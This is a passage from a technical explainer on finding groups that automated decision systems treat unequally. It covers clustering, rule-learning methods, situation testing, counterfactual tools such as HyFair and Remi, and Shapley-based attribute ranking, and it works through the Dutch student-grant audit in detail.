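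At a weight of 3, k-means would separate the 2,000 refused applicants from the 8,000 accepted ones. The clusters' refusal rates would differ by 100 percentage points, but the auditor would learn nothing new. The refused applicants share only their refusal. Among them, 30% are under 25 and 19% work part-time, compared with 20% and 15% of all applicants. Those figures would not lead an auditor to the young part-time workers. Muhammad gave errors more weight than the other attributes but tried several weights to avoid such clusters. Holstege and colleagues left the outcome out of the split, so their clusters always contain people with similar records.

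Muhammad also compared k-means with two methods that look for dense regions of records. k-means found the largest disparity in three of four datasets, and Muhammad judged it the easiest to understand. The density methods did well on artificial data with pockets of errors planted inside larger groups.

### Comparing members with everyone else

The simplest way to describe a cluster is to compare its members with everyone else, one attribute at a time. The City of Amsterdam used two kinds of chart for this. One shows the average of every attribute for the cluster and for the remaining people, and the other shows the distribution of a single attribute in each group. In Muhammad's examples, the charts show that the cluster with the most errors contained more African-American people than the others and that its members were relatively old.

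A cluster with many teenagers and many people over 25 may have an average age close to everyone else's, but its age distribution can reveal the difference. However, each distribution describes only one attribute, so clusters that combine attributes very differently can look identical. Suppose that in a cluster of 1,000 of the lender's applicants, half are under 25 and half work part-time. The cluster could consist of 500 young part-time workers and 500 older people who do not work part-time, or of 500 young people who do not work part-time and 500 older part-time workers. At its usual rates, the lender would refuse about 34% of the first cluster and 18% of the second.

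*PEBAM* (Wilms, Sileno and Haned) measures how alike a cluster's members are on each attribute. For a numerical attribute, it scales the values to run from 0 to 1 and divides their standard deviation by 0.29, the standard deviation of values spread evenly over that range. The attribute is characteristic of the cluster if the result is below 0.1 and irrelevant if it is above 0.9. The program keeps splitting a cluster until every attribute is either characteristic or irrelevant, or until the cluster contains less than 5% of the data.

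This measure can mislead in two ways. An attribute that all members share may be just as common among non-members, in which case it does not distinguish the cluster. And an attribute with values at both extremes has a high standard deviation, so the program would classify age as irrelevant in a cluster made up of the very young and the very old.

The clusters may also change from one run to the next. When Wilms and colleagues ran their program 100 times on the German credit data from different random starting points, they got 47 different sets of clusters, and the most common set appeared only 23 times. An auditor should repeat the clustering before putting much effort into describing the clusters.

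### Trees and rule sets

An auditor can get rules that combine attributes by labelling every record as "in the cluster" or "not in the cluster" and training a decision tree to predict the label. The training algorithm finds the condition that best separates members from non-members, splits the records by it, and repeats this within each part. Every path from the top of the tree to an end point is a rule.

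Suppose a clustering program has returned the 500 young part-time workers as a list. The tree would split first on working hours, because a third of part-time workers belong to the cluster but only a quarter of under-25s do. It would then split the part-time workers by age, producing the rule "part-time and under 25", which matches the list exactly.

Trees are less suitable when a cluster contains several kinds of people, because all of a tree's rules must start with the same attribute. If some members are young part-time workers and others are pensioners with large debts, a tree that starts with working hours will put a condition about hours into the pensioners' rule, even if hours have nothing to do with why they are in the cluster.

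Other programs produce a separate rule for each kind of member. *Explaining Anomalies in Groups with Characterizing Subspace Rules* (Macha and Akoglu, 2017) introduced x-PACS, which takes a set of records labelled as unusual and looks for a few groups among them. An auditor could likewise label the members of a cluster as unusual.

x-PACS first looks along each attribute for intervals in which many labelled records lie close together. It combines the intervals into boxes on two attributes, then three, and drops any box that contains too few labelled records, much as DivExplorer drops rules with too little support. It then reshapes each box into an ellipse, or the equivalent in more dimensions, which takes in labelled records nearby and leaves out as many others as possible. The ellipse's centre plus or minus its radius gives an interval for each attribute, and these intervals form the rule.

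This produces many overlapping rules. To choose among them, x-PACS calculates the length of a message that identifies the labelled records to someone who already has all the data. Listing a labelled record individually takes a fixed number of bits. A rule takes bits to describe its attributes and intervals, and more to identify any unlabelled records it covers by mistake. x-PACS looks for the set of rules that makes the message shortest, so it keeps a rule only if the rule saves more bits than it uses.

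A test on portraits illustrates the trade-off. The labelled pictures showed people with sunglasses or white T-shirts, plus one man with a beard. x-PACS found one rule for the sunglasses and another for the T-shirts, and left the bearded man out as a single exception. When Macha and Akoglu added three more bearded faces, x-PACS also found a rule for beards.

On records of 239 malignant and 444 benign breast tumours, x-PACS produced five rules that together cover 226 of the malignant cases and 17 of the benign ones. One rule requires a clump thickness between 0.84 and 1, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a score for mitoses (dividing cells) between 0 and 0.63. Only the clump thickness has to be large, because the interval for mitoses starts at the lowest possible value, but Macha and Akoglu read the rule as pointing to large values of both. Even people who know the method well can misread a rule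 if they pay more attention to its attributes than to its limits.

Macha and Akoglu compared x-PACS with decision trees and with RIPPER, an established program that learns accurate rules one after another. The table gives averages over nine datasets. Interval width is expressed as a share of the attribute's full range. The last column shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the rules pick out labelled cases in new data.

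| Method | Groups | Conditions per rule | Unlabelled records covered by a rule | Interval width | Score on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, three levels | 3.0 | 2.4 | 7.0% | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Tree, five levels | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.3% | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| RIPPER | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.8% | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| x-PACS | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.5% | 0.23 | 0.88 |

RIPPER's descriptions are the shortest, but x-PACS has tighter intervals and does better on new data. Tight intervals describe the group's members more exactly. Macha and Akoglu also count them as a gain in readability, which is debatable, since the tighter "age 18 to 24" is no easier to read than "under 25".

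The intervals in the written rule describe a rectangle, but x-PACS counted the records inside an ellipse. An ellipse fills 79% of the rectangle around it, and the equivalent shape for four attributes fills only 31% of its box, so a rule with four conditions may cover many people whom x-PACS never counted. An auditor should therefore recount the records that satisfy the written rule.

Some groups have no good short description. On data about irregular heartbeats, x-PACS needed seven rules to cover 93% of the 87 labelled patients, and those rules also covered 35% of the 245 others. Slightly more than half of the patients covered were therefore outside the group the rules were meant to describe.

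### The Dutch student-grant audit

The DUO case is a rare chance to compare a cluster's profile with the rules behind the decisions. The auditing organisation Algorithm Audit examined the student-finance agency's algorithm in 2023, using statistics on students' origins. In 2024 the Dutch education minister apologised for indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background and announced €61 million in compensation. In their clustering study, published in conference proceedings in July 2026, Holstege and colleagues asked whether an auditor without data on origin could have found the same problem.

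The program clustered the 214,599 students from 2014 by the three attributes that DUO used: type of education, age band and distance from the parents' home. It used k-modes and treated the age and distance bands as unordered categories, so ages 15 to 18 counted as no closer to 19 to 20 than to 25 to 50. Holstege and colleagues tried minimum cluster sizes between 5,000 and 30,000 and chose the one that separated the clusters best. They also set aside a fifth of the records to check that the differences were real, and the "high risk" rates there were almost the same as in the full data.

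The table names each cluster after its most typical kind of education. In the Dutch system, higher professional education leads to a degree but is separate from university.

| | University | Higher professional | Vocational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 56,354 | 123,203 | 35,042 |
| Labelled "high risk" | 3% | 19% | 50% |
| Non-European migration background (estimate) | 10% | 17% | 41% |
| Over-represented ages | 19–20 | none | 15–18 and 25–50 |
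| Distance from parents | mostly far | slightly more often 20–50 km | closer than average |

The auditors had no data on individual students' origins. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, gave them the share of students with a non-European migration background for each combination of education, age and distance. To estimate the share in each cluster, the auditors averaged the shares for its combinations, weighted by the number of students. Students with the same combination always belong to the same cluster, so the estimates should be fairly close, apart from rounding errors.

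Without using any data on origin, clustering thus found a group in which students with a non-European migration background were heavily over-represented. This worked as a warning that something needed investigation, but the group's profile is much less reliable as an account of how DUO scored students.

DUO multiplied a score for distance and age by a factor for education. The factor was 1.2 for the lower vocational levels, 1.1 for the higher vocational levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. A total of 60 or more meant "high risk". The table shows the totals for students in higher professional education, whose scores the factor leaves unchanged.

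| Distance from parents | Age 15–18 | 19–20 | 21–22 | 23–24 | 25–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same postcode | 120 | 110 | 105 | 100 | 80 |
| Up to 1 km | 100 | 95 | 85 | 75 | 65 |
| 1–2 km | 95 | 85 | 75 | 65 | 60 |
| 2–5 km | 85 | 75 | 65 | 55 | 45 |
| 5–10 km | 75 | 65 | 55 | 45 | 35 |
| 10–20 km | 50 | 40 | 30 | 25 | 20 |
| 20–50 km | 35 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 |

Before multiplying, DUO also added up to 30 points for some students aged 21 or over whose ages in two official registers differed in particular ways. Apart from this correction, growing older never raised a student's score.

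A student at the higher vocational levels who lived 2 to 5 km from home scored 94 at age 17 and 50 at age 30, so only the 17-year-old was "high risk". Somebody who saw only the profile would probably conclude, wrongly, that DUO was suspicious of both the youngest and the oldest students. The correction cannot explain why older students are over-represented in the vocational cluster, because the program sorted students only by education, age band and distance.

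The data for 2019 fit the earlier explanation that courses and addresses, not age, put these students in the cluster. By then, most students in higher professional education and at university no longer qualified for the grant, and the program found only two clusters. DUO had labelled 46% of the students in the first cluster and 17% in the second "high risk". An estimated 36% of the first cluster and 14% of the second had a non-European migration background. Although DUO was still using its algorithm, the cluster with the higher rate no longer had a surplus of older students. Its members were relatively young, while the other cluster consisted entirely of students over 21.

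The profile also makes education look more important than it was. The university cluster contains only university students and has a "high risk" rate of just 3%, but university students had low scores largely because they tended to live far from their parents. The largest education factor is only one and a half times the smallest, whereas the youngest students scored six times as much if they shared their parents' postcode as they did if they lived more than 50 km away. A 19-year-old university student who lived within a kilometre of their parents scored 76 and was "high risk", while a 17-year-old at the lowest vocational levels who lived 30 km away scored 42 and was not. Beyond 20 km, nobody could reach 60, whatever their age or education.

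Although the vocational cluster has the highest rate, a remedy for that cluster alone would have missed most of the students labelled "high risk" and most students with a non-European background. About 23,000 of the students labelled "high risk" were in the higher professional cluster, compared with about 17,500 in the vocational one. The estimates for migration background imply that roughly two thirds of the students with a non-European background were also outside the vocational cluster.

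The disparity against students with a non-European background, reflected in the estimated 41%, came from the points DUO's formula gave for education and distance. The age scores alone would have reduced it. DUO gave younger students more points, and Holstege and colleagues found that a non-European background was less common among young students and more common among those over 22.

Readable rules could have matched the formula much more closely. Among students who lived 1 to 2 km from home, everyone in vocational education and everyone in higher professional education was "high risk", regardless of age. DivExplorer could have found these two rules in the same records, and it doesn't need data on origin either. With three readable attributes, a rule search is the better first choice. Clustering is more useful when the records contain many numerical measurements or when the attributes have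 no readable meaning.

### Images and speech

A program receives a photograph as a grid of pixels. In the test on portraits, the x-PACS rule for sunglasses was a rule about the darkness of one pixel, and the researchers could make sense of it only by looking at the pictures. To describe a group of images in words, someone must first supply attributes such as "wears glasses" or calculate them from the pixels.

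Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, did both in an audit of models that classify faces as male or female. One of their three datasets, CelebA, already had labels for glasses, hats, make-up and blur. For the other two, they estimated lighting from brightness and image quality from the sharpness of edges, then divided each measurement into low, medium and high. They combined these attributes with race, age and gender, and ranked all groups above a minimum size by the model's accuracy.

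Combining picture conditions with personal characteristics showed much larger drops in accuracy than picture conditions alone. On the UTKFace dataset, one model was right for 92.3% of all images and 86.6% of bright images, the worst result for any single picture condition. When Aslam and colleagues added personal characteristics, accuracy in the worst group fell to 65.9%, 26.4 percentage points below the overall figure. That group may be very small, however, since 29 correct answers out of 44 would give this accuracy.

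Calculated attributes can also measure something other than what their names suggest. A picture may be bright because of strong lighting, or because it shows a pale face or a white wall. If a model does badly on "low illumination" images, skin colour could therefore account for part of the difference in performance. Aslam and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates may not capture everything meaningful about a picture's context.

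Recordings of speech present the same difficulty. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Discovering Bias in Dutch Automatic Speech Recognition*, Jones (2024) measured 17 features of the voices of 300 Dutch speakers, including pitch, speech sounds per second without pauses, and the resonant frequencies of vowels, which depend on tongue position. Jones sorted the speakers into five clusters, using various sets of these features, and compared how many words five speech-recognition systems got wrong for each cluster.

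When people read aloud, clustering them by speaking speed alone showed differences in error rates almost as large as those between the known groups of children, teenagers, older people and non-native speakers. The systems' error rates were 59% to 64% for the slowest cluster and 24% to 29% for the fastest. Clustering by pitch showed very little difference. A cluster formed on a single feature is already a readable rule, such as a range of speeds.

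The clusters also don't match the known groups. In conversations with a machine, Jones found the largest differences with clusters based on vowel frequencies. Four of the five systems did worst on a cluster of 17 speakers, 12 of whom were native Dutch children. One system got 65.6% of the words wrong in this cluster but 52.0% for native children as a whole, so an audit by age group would have understated how badly it served some of these children.

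Jones warns that a feature may be a proxy for a demographic group rather than a cause of the errors. The results suggest that speaking speed is such a proxy. Non-native speakers were the slowest on average, but many native children spoke just as slowly, and the systems' error rates for native children were roughly 15 percentage points lower. "Slow speakers" accurately describes the cluster with the most errors, but speaking faster might not have helped its members much.

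## Learning rules from individual cases of unequal treatment

Rule searches and clustering both rely on rates for whole groups, and these rates mix people in very different circumstances. The lender refuses half of its young part-time applicants, but that rate does not show which of the 250 refused applicants would have got a loan if they had been older.

An auditor can instead label the individuals whom the system treated worse than similar people, and learn rules from the labels.

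### Situation testing with past decisions

Luong, Ruggieri and Turini introduced this approach in 2011, in *k-NN as an Implementation of Situation Testing for Discrimination Discovery and Prevention*. Situation testing is a legal method of gathering evidence. Investigators send out pairs of applicants who are alike except for a protected attribute, such as ethnicity, and see whether both get the same answer. Luong and colleagues imitate this with records of past decisions. For each refused member of a protected group, the auditor does the following:

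1. Find the *k* most similar people in the same group.
2. Find the *k* most similar people outside the group.
3. Subtract the refusal rate of the outsiders from that of the members.
4. Label the case as unequal treatment if the difference reaches a set threshold.

Suppose the protected group is the under-25s, *k* is 10 and the threshold is 0.3. The lender has refused a 23-year-old who works part-time in a shop. It also refused five of the ten under-25s with the most similar income, debts, savings and working hours, but only one of the ten most similar applicants aged 25 or over. The difference in refusal rates is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, which exceeds the threshold, so the auditor labels the case.

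Ten people are few, and chance could produce such a difference. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, therefore subtract a margin of error before they call a difference significant. At the usual 5% level it is

margin = 1.645 × √((*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *k*)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two refusal rates. For the shop worker the margin is 0.30, which leaves a difference of 0.10, still above zero. If the lender had refused two of the older applicants instead of one, the difference would be 0.3 and the margin 0.33. The case would still reach the threshold, but it would no longer be significant. Even a significant result is only initial evidence, which a complainant would still have to argue in court.

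The auditor has to draw the two sets of neighbours separately. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (2015) describes a measure that compares each person with their nearest neighbours from any group. In its example, all black residents are rejected and all white residents are accepted. If everyone's nearest neighbours belong to their own group, each person received the same decision as their neighbours, and the consistency score is perfect.

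### From labels to rules

Luong and colleagues then trained a classification model, such as a decision tree, on the labelled records. The loan data can show how well this might work. Suppose *k* is 10, the threshold is 0.3, and the lender refuses each applicant's neighbours at random, at the table's rates for their age and working hours. The auditor would then label about 75% of the 250 refused young part-time workers (roughly 187 people), but only about 13% of the 350 other refused under-25s (roughly 47).

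A tree trained on these 600 refused applicants would split them by working hours and produce the rule "part-time". A rule's *precision* is the share of people it covers who belong to the group it is meant to describe, here 187 of 250, or 75%. Its *recall* is the share of that group it covers, here 187 of 234, or 80%.

The rule is more reliable than the individual labels it was learned from. The 63 unlabelled part-time workers faced the same odds as the 187 labelled ones, and their labels differ only because of chance variation among their neighbours. An auditor should therefore be careful about telling any single applicant that the lender did or did not treat them unequally.

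A larger *k* reduces this noise. With 50 neighbours on each side, the auditor would label about 84% of the young part-time workers and well under 1% of the others. But some of the 50 neighbours may not be very similar to the person they are compared with, since in a minority of 80 people they would make up most of the group.

Luong and colleagues also used the labels to repair training data. They reversed the decision in each labelled case before training a new model, so that the model would not learn the unequal treatment. A lower threshold removes more unequal treatment but changes more of the original decisions, which reduces accuracy.

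### Which attributes may define similarity

Direct discrimination requires that the people being compared are in comparable situations. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes the European Court of Human Rights, which uses the phrase "relevantly similar". Similarity should therefore be defined by attributes that the lender may lawfully use in its decision. An auditor can misjudge similarity by using too few attributes or too many.

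Suppose the lender refuses everyone with large debts, which is lawful, and the auditor doesn't match applicants on debt. If seven of an applicant's ten young neighbours have large debts and only two of the ten older ones do, the refusal rates differ by 0.5, although age played no part in the decisions. Matching on too much can also hide a real disadvantage. If the lender refuses everyone from certain districts where most residents belong to a minority, matching on postcode hides the disadvantage to that minority. Matching on working hours can hide a disadvantage to women in the same way.

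Pappadà and Pauli (2022), in *Discrimination in machine learning algorithms*, note that the law only partly settles which attributes are legitimate, and that in the United States a jury may have to decide. They also warn that accepting differences based on lawful attributes may perpetuate the past discrimination that made the groups different.

The distance measure also matters. Luong and colleagues calculate a distance for each attribute and average them. For numbers, the distance is the difference divided by the attribute's full range. For categories, it is 0 if two people match and 1 if they don't. Suppose incomes range from €10,000 to €70,000 and the auditor uses only income and housing. A tenant earning €20,000 is then 0.5 away from a homeowner with the same income, but only 0.42 away from a tenant earning €70,000. The two tenants therefore count as more alike, though few lenders would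 agree that they are.

Pappadà and Pauli suspect that neighbourhoods of a fixed size also make the test less sensitive. They instead look for people outside the protected group who match a person exactly on one attribute, then on two, and so on, with numerical attributes grouped into bands. When no match remains, they keep the last comparison that had a match. They repeat this with the attributes in different random orders and average the results.

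They compared the two methods on the Adult census data, with being non-white as the protected attribute and an income above $50,000 as the favourable outcome. They also made versions of the data without discrimination, for example by shuffling race among the records. The exact-matching score differed visibly between the original and these versions, but the nearest-neighbour score, with *k* at 32, hardly changed. However, the exact-matching score uses each person's own outcome, so anyone with an unfavourable outcome scores zero or below even if nobody discriminated. It may be better at detecting discrimination in a dataset than at identifying the people affected.

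Alvarez and Ruggieri question whether to compare people with the same finances. In their example, a bank refuses a woman with a salary of 35,000 and a balance of 7,048. Ordinary situation testing would compare her with men who have similar amounts. But if women earn and save less because they are women, a man with her salary is not really in her position. Alvarez and Ruggieri use equations for the effect of sex on salary and balance to estimate that, as a man, she would have had a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852. They then compare the women most similar to her with the men most similar to this imagined man.

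This version labels more cases than the ordinary one, as expected, because even a bank that ignores sex would refuse men with higher salaries and balances less often. Such a label therefore shows that an existing inequality affects lending, which is closer to indirect discrimination, whereas the 2015 survey treats ordinary situation testing as a measure of direct discrimination. The result also depends on the equations. Alvarez and Ruggieri acknowledge that these express an agreed view of the problem and cannot be checked against a ground truth.

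They also tested for sex and race together. Using two separate tests to find people disadvantaged both as women and as non-white people missed those disadvantaged specifically as non-white women.

### Asking the model about altered records

An auditor who can run the model can copy an applicant's record, change only the protected attributes and see whether the result changes, so they don't need to find similar applicants for comparison.

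*Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) does this with HyFair, a program for testing neural networks. HyFair makes copies of a record with different combinations of protected attributes, such as race, sex and age. It sorts the network's scores for these copies, which run from 0 to 1, into bands 0.05 wide and counts the bands that contain a score. The researchers call this *k-discrimination*, where *k* is the number of bands, not the number of neighbours as in situation testing. If *k* is 1, the protected attributes make almost no difference. If *k* is 19, people with the same job, education and working hours could get almost any score.

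To find the worst cases, HyFair writes two copies of the network as a system of equations and gives both the same unprotected attributes. An optimisation program then looks for the inputs that push the two scores furthest apart. If the scores can't differ by more than 0.05, the network passes. Otherwise, HyFair starts from the record the program found and looks for others with a higher *k*. It uses simulated annealing, a search that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck.

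Passing a fairness check is weaker evidence of fairness than it sounds. HyFair certified two networks trained on bank-marketing data as fair, so Akash and colleagues excluded them from further searches, but an earlier program, Fairify, had found violations in both.

The next step is to explain the worst cases. HyFair creates 5,000 variants of them, calculates *k* for each and labels the top 5% as "high". A decision tree then learns to separate these from the others by their unprotected attributes. For one network trained on the Adult data, a rule describes people who:

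- work between about 39 and 64 hours a week
- are not married to a civilian spouse
- are self-employed or work for a private employer or the federal government
- come from the United States, Cambodia, England, Puerto Rico, Canada or Germany
- have capital gains of at most $11,000.

For this network, *k* averaged 11.7 among records that satisfied the tree's rules and 2.5 among records that broke their conditions. The strange list of countries suggests the rule describes quirks of the network more than any recognisable group of people.

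The rule also doesn't mention race, sex or age. It shows where these attributes have most influence, but the auditor still has to find out which groups the system treats worse. A high *k* doesn't always mean a different decision. If the network approves scores above 0.5, a person whose altered copies score anywhere between 0.05 and 0.45 has a high *k* but never gets approval. Another person, whose copies score 0.48 or 0.52, has a *k* of only 2, but the decision depends on their race or sex.

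Akash and colleagues used the rules as *guardrails*, which stop the network from answering when a record satisfies one of them. They also retrained the network on the discriminatory cases. Their summary says that discriminatory instances for the same Adult network fell from 2,245 to about 770. Their detailed results, shown here, are slightly less favourable.

| Version of the network | Accuracy | Discriminatory instances found | Share of tested records | Average *k* | Highest *k* |
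|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 2,245 | 87.7% | 14.0 | 19.0 |
| Original with guardrails | 83.2% | 955 | 37.6% | 14.2 | 18.2 |
| Retrained | 82.3% | 1,244 | 48.5% | 4.8 | 20.0 |
| Retrained with guardrails | 82.3% | 836 | 37.8% | 5.2 | 19.5 |

Guardrails reduce the number of discriminatory answers by withholding answers, so the network itself is no fairer, and the average *k* of the remaining cases barely changes. Retraining reduces the average but makes the worst case slightly worse. The results also vary between networks. On another Adult network, adding guardrails raised the number of instances found from 1,927 to 2,316. All these figures cover only what a search found in a limited time.

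### Learning from pairs

*Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) seeks to explain which pairs of records a system treats unfairly. Its program, Remi, gives each record a twin with a different protected attribute and adjusts any attributes that must change with it, such as "husband" to "wife". Remi labels the pair fair if the system makes the same decision for both records, and unfair otherwise. A decision tree then learns to predict the label.

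Remi can arrange the data in three ways. It can keep only the original record, with the pair's label. It can enter the original and the twin as separate rows with the same label. Or it can add to the original's row only the twin's values that differ.

The researchers first tested Remi on six short programs with known code, so they could check its rules against the real logic. The table gives the results for the simplest setup, which uses only the original records.

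| Program | Protected attribute | Unfair pairs | Precision | Recall | Unfair pairs covered by the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Ethnicity | 2,250 of 30,000 | 99% | 99% | 13% |
| Reoffending prediction | Sex | 206 of 6,908 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hiring, second program | Ethnicity | 968 of 30,000 | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| The same, after an attempted repair | Ethnicity | 582 of 30,000 | 100% | 100% | 89% |
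| Risk score with random element | Age | 3,286 of 6,908 | 64% | 53% | 2% |
| Second risk score | Age | 2,216 of 6,908 | 100% | 100% | 62% |

The explanation was clearest for the reoffending program. One rule, "aged 20 or under with at most three prior offences", covers all 206 cases in which changing the defendant's sex changed the prediction, and no others.

In the first hiring program, the tree needed 95 rules, and the best of them covers only 301 of the 2,250 unfair pairs. This follows from the program's code, which hires applicants whose college ranks in the top five, or whose years of experience exceed the college's rank minus five. The code doesn't use ethnicity, but in the simulated population, the colleges of one ethnic group rank five places lower. An applicant from the favoured group whose college is outside the top five therefore has an unfair pair if their years of experience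 exceed the college's rank minus five but not the rank itself.

On a chart of college rank against experience, these applicants form a diagonal band. The tree can only make horizontal and vertical cuts, so it has to cover the band with many small boxes. The best rule is one such box, covering applicants from colleges ranked about 15 to 17 with 12 to 15 years of experience. Rules this fragmented suggest that the tree lacks a useful attribute. If the auditor added "experience minus rank", two rules, one for each ethnic group, would cover nearly all the unfair pairs.

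The arrangement of the data can have a similar effect. In the second hiring program, the best rule covers 89% of the unfair pairs when the tree is trained only on the original records, but a single rule with three conditions covers all 968 pairs when each row also contains the twin's values.

Another weakness appears with the risk score that has a random element, where nearly half of the pairs received different decisions, presumably some of them by chance. An auditor of such a system should run each pair several times and compare how often each twin gets the unfavourable outcome.

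Akash and colleagues compared Remi with AFT, which trains a *surrogate model*, a simple, readable model that imitates a more complex one. AFT's trees reproduced the decisions of all three hiring programs almost perfectly but found none of the unfair pairs. A description of how a system decides can therefore be accurate without showing where it treats people unequally. However, the comparison puts AFT at a disadvantage because the researchers stopped it after one round, and it normally runs for many.

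Remi's guardrails cut the unfair decisions in the first hiring program from 2,250 to 2, but they also blocked 2,670 applicants whose pairs were fair. The tree's measured precision of 99% would imply only about 20 such mistakes, so it is a poor guide to how the rules perform as guardrails.

With neural networks, the explanations are much harder to read. For each of twelve Adult networks, Remi produced well over 400 rules, averaging 14 to 19 conditions each. Each network's rules together covered between 41% and 84% of the discriminatory cases that another program had found. The best single rule can still be useful, since in one network a rule with two conditions covered 58% of the cases. In another network, though, the best rule covered 10%.

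### Implausible people and missed proxies

Changing one attribute can produce a person who couldn't exist. HyFair and Remi prevent obvious contradictions, such as a woman recorded as a husband, but other conflicts are harder to catch. Changing only a 55-year-old's age to 20, for example, may create a 20-year-old with a doctorate and three decades of work experience. The network's training data probably contained no such record, so its score for that record may be arbitrary.

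HyFair is especially prone to this problem because it searches for the most extreme responses. Akash and colleagues acknowledge that some of its altered records may be unrealistic. Before acting on a rule, an auditor should count the real people who satisfy it and check whether their scores differ by age, sex or ethnic group. If no real people satisfy the rule, it may still reveal a fault in the network, but it doesn't describe an affected group.

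Altering only a protected attribute can also miss discrimination through proxies. Remi detected this discrimination in the hiring programs only because the researchers had specified that a change of ethnicity also changes the college's rank. For most real systems, nobody knows all such links.

Both kinds of test could have missed the unequal treatment in the Dutch student-finance case. DUO's algorithm did not use origin as an input, so changing a student's origin could not have changed the score. Situation testing would also have found almost nothing if the auditor had matched students on education, age and distance from their parents, because students alike on all three received practically the same score. An auditor who considered education an illegitimate ground and did not match on it could have found differences, because education was a proxy for origin.

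## Ranking the attributes

The rule "under 25 and part-time" has two conditions, and an auditor may want to know which matters more. "Matters more" could mean that a condition better identifies the group's members, or that it contributes more to their refusal rate.

In the loan data, a third of part-time workers belong to the group but only a quarter of under-25s do, so working hours identify its members better than age does. However, age contributes more to the refusal rate, as the calculation below shows.

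Descriptions of clusters usually rank attributes by how well they identify members. According to Pastor and colleagues, FairVis, a visual tool for finding bias, describes each cluster by a few dominant attributes. Such a ranking can mislead a reader who wants to know why the system treated those members as it did. In the Dutch student-grant audit, being over 25 helped identify the vocational cluster but could not have raised anyone's score.

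### Dividing a gap among conditions

DivExplorer ranks conditions by their contribution to the gap. It calculates each contribution using the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here, the method divides the gap among the conditions.

The lender refuses under-25s at a rate 10 percentage points above its overall rate, part-time workers at a rate 5 points above it, and people who are both at a rate 30 points above it. The amount a condition adds depends on whether it is added first or second, so the Shapley value averages the amounts from both orders.

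| Order | Added by "under 25" | Added by "part-time" |
|---|---|---|
| "Under 25" first | 10 | 20 |
| "Part-time" first | 25 | 5 |
| Average | 17.5 | 12.5 |

The shares add up to the full 30 points. The two conditions account for 10 and 5 points on their own, and the remaining 15 appear only when they occur together. The Shapley value gives each condition half of those 15 points. This equal split is a convention, and the data don't show that age is responsible for exactly half.

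For a rule with *n* conditions, the share of a condition *c* is

share of *c* = Σ [|*J*|! (*n* − |*J*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [gap(*J* and *c*) − gap(*J*)]

The sum runs over every set *J* of the rule's other conditions, including the empty set, whose gap is zero. |*J*| is the number of conditions in *J*. For a rule with two conditions, both weights are ½, as in the table. DivExplorer has already calculated all the gaps in the sum, because every shorter version of a rule also passes the support threshold.

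### How the ranking depends on the rule

Pastor and colleagues applied this to the COMPAS rule about black men aged 25 to 45 with more than three prior offences. Having more than three prior offences contributes most to the gap, followed by race. Sex contributes little, since removing the condition "men" would only reduce the gap from 22.0 to 21.1 points.

This ranking holds only for that rule. *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification* (Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, 2021) reports a different top rule at a lower minimum support of 1.75%, or about 100 people. It covers men under 25 with more than three prior offences, whose false positive rate is 68%. Age and prior offences contribute about equally, and sex again contributes little. Race receives no share because it is not in the rule. An auditor who reported only the top rule could therefore make race look important or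 irrelevant by changing the support threshold.

An attribute's rank also depends on which type of error is measured. In the Adult census data, "no capital gains" contributes very little to the largest gap in false positives but is one of the main contributors to the largest gap in false negatives, which is among unmarried people aged 28 or under who work at most 40 hours a week.

### Conditions that shrink a gap

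For the lender's under-25s, "not part-time" is a corrective condition because it shrinks the gap from 10 points to 3.3. "25 or over" is not corrective for part-time workers because it moves their refusal rate further from the average, from 5 points above to 7.5 points below.

Despite its name, a corrective condition can remove an advantage as well as a disadvantage. Among COMPAS defendants with no prior offences and a jail stay of less than a week, the false positive rate is 4.4 points below average, but for the black defendants among them it is only 0.3 points below. "Black" therefore counts as corrective, even though these defendants miss out on most of the benefit of a clean record. An auditor should always check whether the original gap was an advantage or a disadvantage.

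A condition can also have opposite effects that cancel out. In the rule "25 or over and part-time", the Shapley share of "part-time" is zero because the condition adds 5 points when it comes first and subtracts 5 when it follows "25 or over". A share of zero therefore does not show that working hours are irrelevant to these applicants.

### Ranking conditions across all rules

DivExplorer ranks conditions for a whole dataset by their *global divergence*. For each condition, it adds the condition to every rule that does not already use the same attribute and averages the changes in the gap, giving each rule length equal weight. It then divides this average by the number of values the attribute can take.

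For the lender, "under 25" adds 10 points on its own, 25 points when combined with "part-time", and 4.2 when combined with "not part-time". The last two average 14.6, and the average of that and 10 is 12.3. Age has two bands, so the global divergence is half of this, or 6.2. The same calculation gives 3.1 for "part-time". These figures are useful only for comparing conditions. The averaging also gives the 1,500 part-time workers as much weight as the 8,500 other applicants, and DivExplorer leaves out any combination below the minimum support.

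In the COMPAS data, being black has almost as large a global divergence as having more than three prior offences, even though the gaps for these attributes alone are about 5 and 13 points respectively. In the Adult data, a master's degree has the largest gap of any single condition but a much smaller global divergence, and it does not appear in the top rules.

Pastor and colleagues also tested the measure on their artificial data, where they had planted errors in combinations of three attributes. The gaps for single conditions did not reveal these attributes, and some unrelated attributes had larger gaps by chance. Global divergence ranked the attributes used to plant the errors first.

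This success depended on using false positives as the measure. Suppose a lender has 2,500 applicants in each combination of age and hours, and refuses all part-time workers under 25, all older people who do not work part-time, and nobody else. Each condition on its own then has a gap of zero and a global divergence of zero, because "under 25" raises the refusal rate by 50 points among part-time workers and lowers it by 50 points among the others. When all combinations are equally common and the measure is a plain rate such as refusals, a condition's global divergence is always its own gap divided by the number of values its attribute can take.

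In the artificial data, the increases and decreases did not cancel, because only half of the records in the planted groups counted towards the false positive rate, while all records elsewhere did. An auditor looking for combined effects should therefore read the rules as well as the global ranking.

### Dividing the gap between two groups
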